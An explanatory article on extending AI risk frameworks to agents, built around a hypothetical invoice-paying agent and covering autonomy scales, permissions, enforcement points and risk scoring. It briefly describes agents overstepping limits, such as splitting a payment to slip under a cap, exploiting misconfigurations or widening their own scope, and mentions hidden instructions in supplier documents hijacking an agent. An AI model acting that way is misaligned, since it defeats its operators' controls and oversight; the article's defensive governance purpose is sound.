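# Adapting AI Risk Frameworks to Agents: Autonomy Levels, Inventories, Decision Logs and Human Escalation

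## What do general AI risk frameworks leave open for agents?

An AI risk framework is a published set of practices for finding, measuring and limiting the harm that an organisation's AI systems might cause. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. Its requirements are easiest to apply to a system that produces an output for a person to use, such as a credit score or a ranking of job applicants. Companies have since begun to deploy AI agents, which take actions themselves, and governments and universities have extended the frameworks to cover them. These additions deal with how far an agent may act alone, who is responsible for it, what records it leaves and when a person has to step in.

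### Agents, tools and sub-agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Ordinary software passes the model's choices to the tools and the results back to the model, repeating this cycle until the agent finishes, fails or hits a limit. A sub-agent is an agent that receives part of a task from another agent and may have its own tools.

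This definition is close to the official US one, which appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The US definition covers systems that take in information and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Such a system typically has at least one generative model plus the software that gives it tools, and it may contain several sub-agents.

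The agencies call such a system an "SI agent", where SI stands for "super intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The federal term therefore includes spam filters and is much broader than "superintelligence" as the technology industry usually uses it, to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

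Existing statutes, regulations and contracts still use "artificial intelligence". Dickey (2026), a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, writes in *AI by any other name?* that the practical problem is how to manage two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages, and reported that California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The president's science adviser had 60 days from the order, until November 28, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence, so the meaning may still change. For now, anyone looking for federal guidance on agents has to search under both terms.

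### How an agent's failure differs from a wrong answer

The finance department of a hypothetical company uses an agent to handle about 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The invoice agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and pays up to $1,000 on its own authority. It can also request changes to supplier records, for example when a supplier writes that it has changed banks. Its two sub-agents are a document reader, which extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank details, and a record checker, which compares these with the company's orders and supplier file.

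Suppose a supplier sends the same bill twice under two invoice numbers. If a chatbot wrongly tells a clerk that the second invoice is new, the clerk still has a chance to notice before paying. The invoice agent, making the same mistake, pays the bill again. NIST took this ability to act as its starting point when it asked industry for information on agent security in January 2026. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, quotes the request's description of agents as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments".

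Errors also build up over steps. If an agent gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole task right with probability *p*ⁿ. If an invoice takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 99.8% of the time, it gets about 99% of invoices right (0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99), and roughly 20 of the month's 2,000 invoices contain an error. At the same reliability, it gets a 200-step task right only 67% of the time. Independence is a simplification, so these estimates can be too high or too low. An agent may notice an earlier mistake and fix it, but if the document reader misreads an order number, the record checker receives the wrong number as fact and may find a record that matches it.

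Some of the agent's actions can have effects that nobody can undo. An honest supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but money that reaches a fraudster's account is usually gone. Requests to change supplier records are therefore dangerous even though they move no money. If someone approves a false change of bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. The $1,000 limit also gives only partial protection, because it caps each payment but not the total. With 2,000 invoices at the limit, the agent could pay out $2 million in a month without exceeding its authority.

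A duplicate payment of $600 is an error inside the agent's limits. Splitting a $1,500 bill into two $750 payments to get under the threshold would be different, and might count as a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use that term for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They give unauthorised financial transactions as one example.

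### What the general frameworks ask for

The AI RMF is voluntary and non-binding, as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its policy database under *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). NIST sorted its contents into four functions, each with numbered requirements. One from each gives the flavour:

- Govern deals with policies, roles and accountability. Under GOVERN 1.6 an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and funds that work according to its risk priorities.
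- Map deals with the setting in which a system operates and the risks that come with it. Under MAP 3.5 the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight.
- Measure deals with testing and tracking. Under MEASURE 2.4 the organisation monitors how the system and its components function and behave in production.
- Manage deals with the response to risks. Under MANAGE 2.4 the organisation has ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results depart from its intended use, and the people responsible know who they are.

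Two other general documents often accompany it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, adds requirements for a management system (policies, risk assessments, internal audits, continual improvement) that an outside auditor can certify. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 lists twelve risks that generative models create or worsen, such as confident false statements, with suggested actions for each. A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of system or use.

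Nothing in these texts excludes agents, and the finance department could apply all four requirements above to its invoice agent. It might write one line in the inventory ("invoice agent, finance"), name the finance manager as overseer, review accuracy at the end of each month and make sure that someone can switch the agent off. A reasonable auditor might accept all of that, but the company would still not know which payments have to wait for the manager, or whether the document reader also has the credentials to pay. A fault that began on the 3rd of the month could affect most of the 2,000 invoices before the review. Switching off the main agent might leave a sub-agent running, or a batch of payments already on its way to the bank.

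NIST wrote the AI RMF for every sector and every kind of AI, and deliberately left the details to each organisation. Most of what is missing for agents is this kind of detail. When a system acts at machine speed, these details determine whether oversight happens before or after it acts.

### The controls that fill the gaps

The proposals for agents share a small vocabulary. An autonomy level measures how far an agent acts without human involvement. The permitted level is the highest that the organisation allows for a given kind of action, regardless of what the agent is capable of. An agent inventory is a maintained record of deployed agents, with their owners, tools, permissions and autonomy levels. A delegation path is the chain of authorisations from a responsible person, through one or more agents, to an action. A decision log is a chronological record of an agent's instructions, inputs,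 choices and actions, and of whose authority it acted under.

Other terms apply while the agent is running. Behavioural drift is an unauthorised change in the agent's pattern of behaviour relative to a recorded baseline. Escalation means passing a decision from the agent to a human, or to a more senior human. An approval gate blocks an action until an authorised person approves it. An enforcement point is software outside the model that can allow, block or escalate each tool call.

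| Gap | Nearest AI RMF requirement | Control for agents | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | MAP 3.5 (human oversight) | Permitted autonomy level for each kind of action | Pays alone up to $1,000; can only request record changes |
| Delegation | GOVERN 1.6 (inventory) | Agent inventory with delegation paths | Finance manager → invoice agent → document reader |
| Runtime monitoring | MEASURE 2.4 (monitoring in production) | Decision logs, drift measurement, escalation through enforcement points | An alert when record-change requests double in a week |
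| Incident response | MANAGE 2.4 (deactivation) | Tested plan to stop, contain and trace agents | Stop all three agents, withdraw payment credentials, trace payments |

The rows depend on one another. An alert about record-change requests helps little if the inventory does not show who owns the agent, and nobody can trace payments after an incident unless a log was already in place.

### Where NIST's own work stands

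NIST states on its AI RMF site that it is revising the framework. The changes it lists come from the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerns agents, so the agent proposals still build on version 1.0, and it would be unwise to wait for the revision to settle the questions above.

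NIST is working on agents separately. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and pointed to two consultations in the announcement. One was a request for information on agent security, due March 9, and the other was a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, open for comment until April 2. NIST also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. On November 9 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, open for comment until December 18. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned reference page, also lists planned versions of NIST's standard security controls for generative and agentic AI. It gives their expected release as the second half of 2026, with no fixed date, which is weak evidence for a timetable.

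Most of this is security work, covering who an agent is, what it may access and how an attacker might hijack it. These questions matter for the invoice agent, since anybody can send it a document with hidden instructions. But the duplicate payment involved no attacker, so a taxonomy of attacks gives the finance manager little help with it. The October *Key Practices* comes closer to helping because it directly addresses agents that exceed their authority unprompted. The agencies wrote its ten practices, which run from preparation to public reporting, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

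### The main extensions for agents

Outside NIST, the document that stays closest to the AI RMF is the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, dated February 2026 in PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Five of its six authors had also worked on the centre's earlier profile for general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The newer profile keeps the AI RMF's four functions and fills them with practices for agents. Its premise is that approaches centred on the model miss risks that arise when a system makes decisions and pursues sub-goals independently. The centre's launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management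 Profile*, makes the more measured claim that agents present many of the same risks as other advanced AI and that their independence adds new ones. That seems right, because the invoice agent can misread a document just as a chatbot can, but the agent's error is followed by a payment. The profile is a university publication, so nobody is required to follow it.

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI a month earlier, on January 22, 2026. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed it from a general framework of 2020, and the responsible ministry announced it in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and the ministry calls it a living document. It has four parts:

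- Assess and bound the risks before deployment, by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable, by defining significant checkpoints that need human approval.
- Apply technical controls through the agent's life, such as baseline tests and access only to approved services.
- Enable end users to take responsibility, through transparency and training.

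For the invoice agent, a change of bank details is an obvious place for a checkpoint. The ministry also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well. This complicates the second part of its framework, because a manager who has approved 500 sound requests may not read the next one carefully.

The third document is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, 2026 as joint guidance with the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies highlight three risks: privilege escalation (an agent gaining access rights it should not have), emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability. They recommend that organisations deny agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems, and add strong identity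 management, threat modelling and continuous monitoring. These are also recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. An organisation that followed them would give the document reader no payment tool, because it can do its job without one.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, hosts another draft agent profile of the AI RMF on its Labs site. NIST did not issue this draft, so it is useful as an unofficial source of ideas but lacks the standing of the government documents.

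Ignoring all four frameworks does not in itself break any rule, but companies that use agents still have other legal obligations. In Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, lawyers at Wiley Rein advise companies to check how agents affect their existing obligations in cybersecurity, privacy, recordkeeping and third-party risk. The invoice agent's payments, for example, go into the same accounts as everyone else's. A company can also bind itself by promising a customer that it follows one of these frameworks.

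### Extending frameworks or enforcing rules at run time

The documents above mostly extend the risk management processes that organisations already have. CISA and its partners advise companies to manage agent risks in line with their existing cybersecurity frameworks, and the Berkeley profile is designed as an extension. The argument for this approach is largely practical. A company with an inventory, a risk committee and an incident process can add fields and thresholds to them, and its auditors already know where to look. A separate regime for agents would divide responsibility for systems that share data, staff and suppliers.

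The other view is that agent governance should begin with software that checks actions as they happen, because a written policy cannot block an action by itself. A rule that the invoice agent must not pay more than $1,000 is sure to block a $1,001 payment only if software between the agent and the bank rejects the call. The company should also put the rule in the agent's instructions, but compliance with those instructions depends on the same model whose mistakes the rule is meant to contain. NIST, NSA and CISA lend this view some support by advising organisations to design security controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An invoice agent with a few narrow tools is a milder case than the very capable agents they had in mind, but the same reasoning applies.

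Runtime enforcement is also limited because code enforces only what somebody has specified. A $1,000 cap is easy to program, but an instruction such as "Do not pay suspicious invoices" must first be made more specific. Even with the cap, a check on single payments will allow two $900 payments against one $1,800 order unless somebody foresaw the split and wrote a rule about totals. Somebody also has to set the cap, answer for it and decide who may raise it, all of which the Govern function covers.

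The enforcement view therefore doesn't remove the need for a framework or its paperwork, though its supporters seem to be right that a framework extended only through documents doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The October *Key Practices* combine the two approaches. The agencies tie them to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and also call for a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. The finance department could do the same by identifying, for each rule, which check would block a violation or which person would see it in time to act. A few lines of code in front of the payment tool can enforce the $1,000 cap, but changes to a supplier's bank details need a person who has enough information to tell a real request from a false one.

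## What does an autonomy level describe?

The finance department now lets one agent pay small bills alone but requires a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details. An autonomy level is supposed to summarise rules like these in a number. More than ten published scales offer such numbers, and their ratings often differ because they measure different things.

### Capability, permission, supervision and harm

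Four questions about an agent have separate answers:

- What can it do? The invoice agent's model could almost certainly enter a supplier's new bank details correctly if it had the tool.
- What may it do? The company lets it pay up to $1,000, but lets it only request changes to supplier records.
- How closely do people supervise it? A clerk could approve every payment, watch a live list of payments, or look at the accounts once a month.
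- How much harm could its actions cause? This depends on the size of a possible loss and on whether anybody can reverse it.

Tools make capability easy to confuse with permission, because an agent that has been given a tool appears to have permission to use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system "without authorizing everything it might do there". For example, the login that the record checker needs to read the supplier file might also let it edit the file.

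A single autonomy scale can put very different agents at the same level. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* contrasts a read-only agent that runs all day unprompted with an agent that can change records but needs approval each time. The two pose different risks and need different controls, but both could be rated "medium autonomy".

One remedy is to use two scales, as Safin and Balta (2026) do in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They grade supervision separately from agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect. Their agency scale starts at L1 with reasoning over supplied text. L3 adds read-only access to outside sources, L4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and L5 adds changes that are hard to undo, including payments. A manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover, because reversibility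 depends on the action itself. Safin and Balta also expect a trade-off in which an agent with less supervision should have less agency, because people will catch fewer of its errors. This is plausible, though they offer it as a sketch, not a measured relationship.

Papers in other fields reach similar conclusions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) records reversibility, access to sensitive data and the effect on customers and markets alongside an agent's autonomy tier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that researchers report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk.

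### The five user roles

Several later schemes borrow their supervision scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The level is therefore a design decision, and the same model with the same tools could work at any of the five. Their running example is a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. What changes from level to level is the user's role:

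- L1, operator: the user plans the work and does most of it. The agent helps when the user calls on it, for instance by summarising a report, and avoids choices that depend on the user's preferences.
- L2, collaborator: both plan and both act. The user edits the agent's draft plan, perhaps keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any point.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking control directly.
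- L4, approver: the agent plans and acts. It involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires approval. The user can specify such actions in advance.
- L5, observer: the agent plans and does everything. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off, but has no other influence on it.

L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart. Before writing up its findings, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent would propose a bullet-pointed document and wait for the user's approval.

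A "user" in this scheme is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another agent. The invoice agent, for example, is the user of its document reader. If the document reader worked at L4, the invoice agent would give the approvals, so a sub-agent's level does not establish that any human is involved.

An autonomy level also does not measure harm. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that can do so once a user clicks "approve", and judge the risks to be similar. They use the comparison to criticize corporate safety frameworks that set the danger threshold at whether an agent can complete a task unaided.

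*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 prominent agents, using public documents and some correspondence with developers but no experimental tests. Most of the agents covered a range of levels, so a buyer would learn very little from one level for the whole product. ChatGPT Agent answers questions (L1) and acts on websites (L4) in the same interface, and users may not anticipate which request will trigger a real action. Users of HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, are closely involved while setting an agent up (L1 to L3), but the finished agent can run at L5 when a change in the data triggers it.

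### Autonomy certificates and how to test for them

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the maximum level at which an agent can operate. The certificate would hold for one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) in one environment. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised submission. A new tool or environment would require renewal. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

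They suggest running the tests as an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator picks a pass rate, *T*, and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches *T*, the evaluator rates it L5. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at L4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at L3. This continues until the agent reaches *T*, and the kind of help it needed determines its level.

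The result of this test depends heavily on competence, which the levels are meant to keep separate from autonomy. If an invoice agent handles 99% of test invoices correctly on its own, it is L5 with *T* at 98% but L4 or lower with *T* at 99.5%, with no change to its design. An unreliable agent that never asks for help would receive a low level because it needs a lot of help, and would then go on acting alone in deployment. The standby user's log of the agent's requests would show some of this, but the pass rate still decides when the test stops. Certifying an agent as "no higher than L4" seems to need a different test, one that presents the agent with actions requiring approval and counts how often it goes ahead without it.

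### The same number on different scales

Graded scales of this kind go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Several newer scales adapt the six levels of driving automation in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Those six levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the whole car.

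The Berkeley profile has six levels, L0 to L5. The cable and media company Comcast grades "agency" from AG-1 to AG-5, mainly by what a system can do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use one scale for an agent's capability (C1 to C5) and another for the autonomy the organisation allows it (A1 to A5). They work at ExxonMobil, whose process for reviewing AI projects builds on the AI RMF.

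| Scheme | What it grades | Lowest level | Level 4 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, L1–L5 | The user's role | User plans; agent helps on request | Agent acts; user approves consequential actions | User can only observe or switch off |
| Berkeley profile, L0–L5, as PPC Land describes it | Degree of autonomy | No autonomy; direct human control | Needs emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions | Full autonomy; users observe (same safeguards as L4) |
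| Comcast, AG-1–AG-5 | Mainly capability | One model call, no tools or memory | Read and write tools; mostly autonomous actions | Unbounded actions that events can trigger |
| Zheng and colleagues, C1–C5 | Capability | Recognises patterns when called | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Can run entire operations |
| Zheng and colleagues, A1–A5 | Permission | Acts only when a person invokes it | Person sets goals and limits but approves no individual action | Person sets policies; agent decides within them |

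The scales conflict most at level 4. Feng's L4 agent stops for approval before a consequential action, while an A4 agent at ExxonMobil would carry on even if the action were irreversible. A company that asked a supplier for a "level 4 agent" could reasonably receive either.

Two scales can also use the same label for different levels of autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), like ExxonMobil, has levels called A2 and A3. Its A2 agent can carry out a consequential action once a human approves it, whereas ExxonMobil's only gives advice. Its A3 agent acts alone within set bounds, whereas ExxonMobil's works under supervision. Role names are inconsistent too. A collaborator is level 2 for Feng and colleagues, but "AI as a collaborator" is level 3 on a scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

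Some scales also require an agent to recognise its own limits. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a scale by Mirsky, on which an L3 agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human. The agents in that study could by themselves send emails, run commands on a computer and manage files, but they appeared to be only L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. A low level on this scale therefore does not mean that an agent is harmless.

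Comcast's scale mixes the four questions together. AG-3 covers multi-step reasoning with "mostly human-approved actions", while AG-4 covers "mostly autonomous actions" and more powerful tools. But if a manager stopped requiring approval for an AG-3 agent's actions, the agent would no longer fit the AG-3 description, even though it had gained no new ability.

These differences between scales could eventually affect who is held liable in court for an agent's mistake. The think tank interface has proposed a five-level scheme in which liability stays largely with the user at levels 1 and 2, begins to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, and falls more heavily on developers and providers at level 5. A contract is safer if it names the scale or says which actions need approval and from whom.

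One advantage of the ExxonMobil scheme is that Zheng and colleagues have used it on two deployed systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its sub-agents is C3, but together they can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", so the company rates the whole system C4. It runs at A3 because an unchecked repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but only gives advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that an organisation can deliberately give an agent less autonomy than its capability would allow. They are weaker evidence that the levels are reliable, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how consistently different teams assign them to future work.

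### One level per agent or one per kind of action

The invoice agent is allowed to match invoices to orders unobserved, but needs approval to change a supplier's bank details. The whole agent fits L4 on Feng's scale quite well. An agent that paused before every payment, or only before those above $50,000, would also fit L4. The level shows that some actions need approval, but not which ones. AG-4 on Comcast's scale has the same weakness.

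On the ExxonMobil scales, the invoice agent is roughly C3 because it follows an established workflow, and C3 agents can go no higher than A3. At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or have a mechanism that limits the damage. A change of bank details meets this requirement because a person approves it. A $600 payment does so only if the finance department accepts the $1,000 cap as enough protection. Otherwise, the payment belongs at A4, which this agent is not allowed to reach. Whether the cap is enough is a good question to raise, but it concerns only this kind of action.

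In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) sets a separate autonomy level for each kind of action in a workflow. The matrix is a table with one row for each workflow in which an AI's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Besides the autonomy column, it has columns for the accountable person, the point where someone can approve or undo an action, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the decision. Zeltser wrote it for security teams but notes that the same columns would work for an agent that pays invoices.

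In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser sorts actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. There are also five levels. At Manual, a person does all the work. At Advisory, the AI recommends and a person acts. At Supervised, the AI acts after a person approves. At Conditional, it acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At Independent, it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. The finance department might fill in its row like this:

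| Action | Class | Level | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Read | Independent | Audits a sample |
| Add a note to an invoice | Write | Independent | Audits a sample |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Write | Supervised | Approves each change |
| Pay up to $1,000 | Spend | Conditional | Handles exceptions |
| Pay more than $1,000 | Spend | Advisory | Makes the payment |

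The five classes are too coarse here because they group both "write" actions together, even though a wrong note is only a nuisance and wrong bank details can be very expensive. The department can start with the classes, but it has to divide actions by how much harm a mistake could do.

A single level for the whole agent would require either too much human review or too little. At the Supervised level, someone would have to approve about 2,000 payments a month, or roughly 95 every working day. At the Independent level, a false change of bank details would go through without review.

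Giving each agent a single level still has advantages. One level is easier to remember and to compare across a company, and Zheng and colleagues kept their levels few and simple so that lawyers and risk staff could apply them as well as engineers. A long list of separate permissions can also hide risks that arise when actions combine. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile warns that an agent's risk is more than the sum of its functions. For example, matching invoices changes nothing by itself, but a false match can lead directly to a payment that no person sees. The department should therefore consider the payment when it sets the level for matching.

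A separate level for each kind of action seems clearly better for setting permissions, and a single level is useful mainly as a summary. The highest level among actions that are hard to undo is a more informative summary than the agent's highest level overall. For the invoice agent, that level is Conditional, because of the small payments. Its highest level overall is Independent, but only because of its matching and its notes.

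Setting levels this way also shows where a change in the process could make more autonomy safe. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. It can handle routine removals alone if it moves the emails to a quarantine, where staff can restore them, but this would be unwise if it deleted them permanently. Similarly, the finance department could hold its agent's payments for a day so that staff had time to cancel a duplicate.

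### Agents that change their own scope

An agent can take on work that nobody planned for it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* makes this a central criticism of the Berkeley profile. The profile acknowledges that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives, but the critique argues that the profile's recommended autonomy levels and permissions suit a static deployment. Running agents select tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified beforehand. If an invoice has no order number, the invoice agent might decide to email the supplier and ask for it. An assessment that covered only reading, matching and paying would then no longer describe what the agent does.

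This is a serious objection to a level as a description, but it is much weaker against a permitted level, which is a limit that the organisation imposes from outside. A change in the agent's plan does not change its permission. If the department has not allowed the agent to send messages, an enforcement point can block the email, however sensible the agent's reasons. Stanford Law School's own remedy works this way, with software that compares each intended action with the approved ones and blocks any mismatch before it takes effect. Somebody must first decide what is approved, so the critique supports levels that software enforces.

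A firm still needs to check that the limit holds in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats an agent's configuration as initial evidence of its tier and uses the agent's observed behaviour to confirm that tier. An agent with no profile gets status U, and the firm then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the idea of levels a fallacy. It argues that the EU AI Act, NIST and Singapore's framework all treat autonomy as a matter of degree, when it is a break in how a system is built. Numbering the levels does wrongly imply that the steps between them are even, but a scale can also mark where a break occurs. In the SANS summary, Zeltser puts the biggest jump between Supervised and Conditional, because there people stop approving every action beforehand. The invoice agent crosses that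 line for small payments but not for bank details, which is more useful to know than whether the agent as a whole is "autonomous".

Limits on kinds of action are harder to enforce when one tool can do almost anything. The invoice agent has separate tools for reading, paying and requesting changes, so software can identify the kind of action from the tool the agent calls. All five browser agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues work by clicking, typing and navigating on web pages. One click might open an invoice and the next might pay it, so an enforcement point that receives only "click" cannot determine which permitted level applies.

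## Who decides an agent's permitted level, and on what evidence?

Someone has to approve the finance department's table of levels and answer for it. In *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), the owner of a business line scores how much harm an agent could do, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. The paper is about financial institutions, but a second signature makes sense anywhere, because the owner's team gains most from fewer approvals. At ExxonMobil, according to Zheng and colleagues, the decision goes through a review process that the company has run for two years, with a standard questionnaire and trained risk advisers.

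Put together from the published schemes, the decision has six steps:

1. Classify each tool by what it reaches and whether anyone can undo its effects.
2. Look for tools that are more dangerous together than apart.
3. Score the proposed use.
4. Set the permitted level for each kind of action.
5. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk.
6. Fix a review date, and list the changes that would force an earlier review.

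### Classifying the tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj sort tools into four classes and give each a weight: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1.0 for reading from external sources, 2.5 for changes that someone can reverse and 5.0 for changes that nobody can. The invoice agent's tools might come out like this:

| Tool | What it reaches | Can anyone undo it? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | A document that an outsider wrote | Nothing to undo | 1.0 |
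| Look up an order | Internal database | Nothing to undo | 0.5 |
| Look up a supplier | Internal database | Nothing to undo | 0.5 |
| Add a note to an invoice | Internal database | Yes | 2.5 |
| Request a record change | A person's approval queue | Yes, until approval | 2.5 |
| Pay up to $1,000 | The bank and the supplier | Only sometimes | 5.0 |

The first weight is debatable. An invoice sits on the company's own server, which suggests 0.5, but a stranger may have written it.

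This kind of list misses combinations, such as being able to read a stranger's text and then send money. Version 1.5 of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends taint tracing, in which an organisation maps its workflows to see how untrusted data can move through them. For the invoice agent, the path runs from the supplier's PDF through the document reader to the payment tool. The department could restrict what passes along this path by letting the document reader send on only fixed fields, such as the amount and the order number. A sentence hidden in the PDF would then never reach the agent that pays, although a false amount still could.

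IMDA lists ten factors for the next step, five that affect the severity of a failure and five that affect its likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to those systems and pick up malicious instructions from them. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, but three other schemes have an explicit scoring rule.

### Scoring the invoice agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj calculate a risk score, *R*, from three inputs:

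R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

*I* is impact, from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks things up gets 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker gets 5, and one that can write to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the sum of the tool weights, capped at 20. The highest possible score is 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are Tier 2, and the rest are Tier 3. Before running, a Tier 1 agent must pass tests that include attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions, while a Tier 3 agent needs only a check on its outputs.

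The invoice agent's tool weights add up to 12. Its autonomy score is 4, which Narayanan and Nagaraj define as escalating exceptions while nobody reviews routine actions. The impact score is a matter of opinion. The agent does more than recommend, but each payment is capped, so suppose the finance manager picks 7 and the risk officer agrees. Then R = 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 12 = 21.6, which is Tier 2. They don't have to agree exactly, because any impact score from 5 to 9 would give the same tier, but a 4 would put the agent in Tier 3 and a 10 would put it in Tier 1.

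The payment tool contributes only 2.0 of those 21.6 points. Narayanan and Nagaraj kept the tool term small so that a long list of harmless tools could not make an agent look dangerous. For example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2 under their formula but would score 32 if the weights were simply added to I × A. Their claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier holds for agents with low impact and autonomy, like the indexer, but not in general. In their own inventory, an agent that values collateral gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy, which is Tier 3, and its tools raise its score to 15.8, which is Tier 2.

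*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* works differently. An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

- how it acts: autonomy, scope of decisions, whether its actions chain together or loop, and what it has authority to do;
- how far the effects go: reach into other systems, how many people a failure would affect, reversibility, and control over other agents;
- what it does with data: memory, sensitivity, the risk from combining pieces of information, and the routes by which data can leave.

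A single score of 3 makes the agent High risk, and so does level L5 on Feng's scale of user roles. Otherwise, an agent that scores 1 on everything is Low, and any other agent is Medium. The assessor also averages the twelve scores and compares the result with a threshold of 1.5, which is supposed to separate Low from Medium. Under these rules the average cannot change the rating, because an agent with all 1s always averages 1 and a single 2 is already enough for Medium.

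The invoice agent would be High risk under ARC, because the rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority" and another 3 for reaching third-party systems. The matching controls are heavy for $600 payments. They include outside validation and regulatory reporting, and may include board approval.

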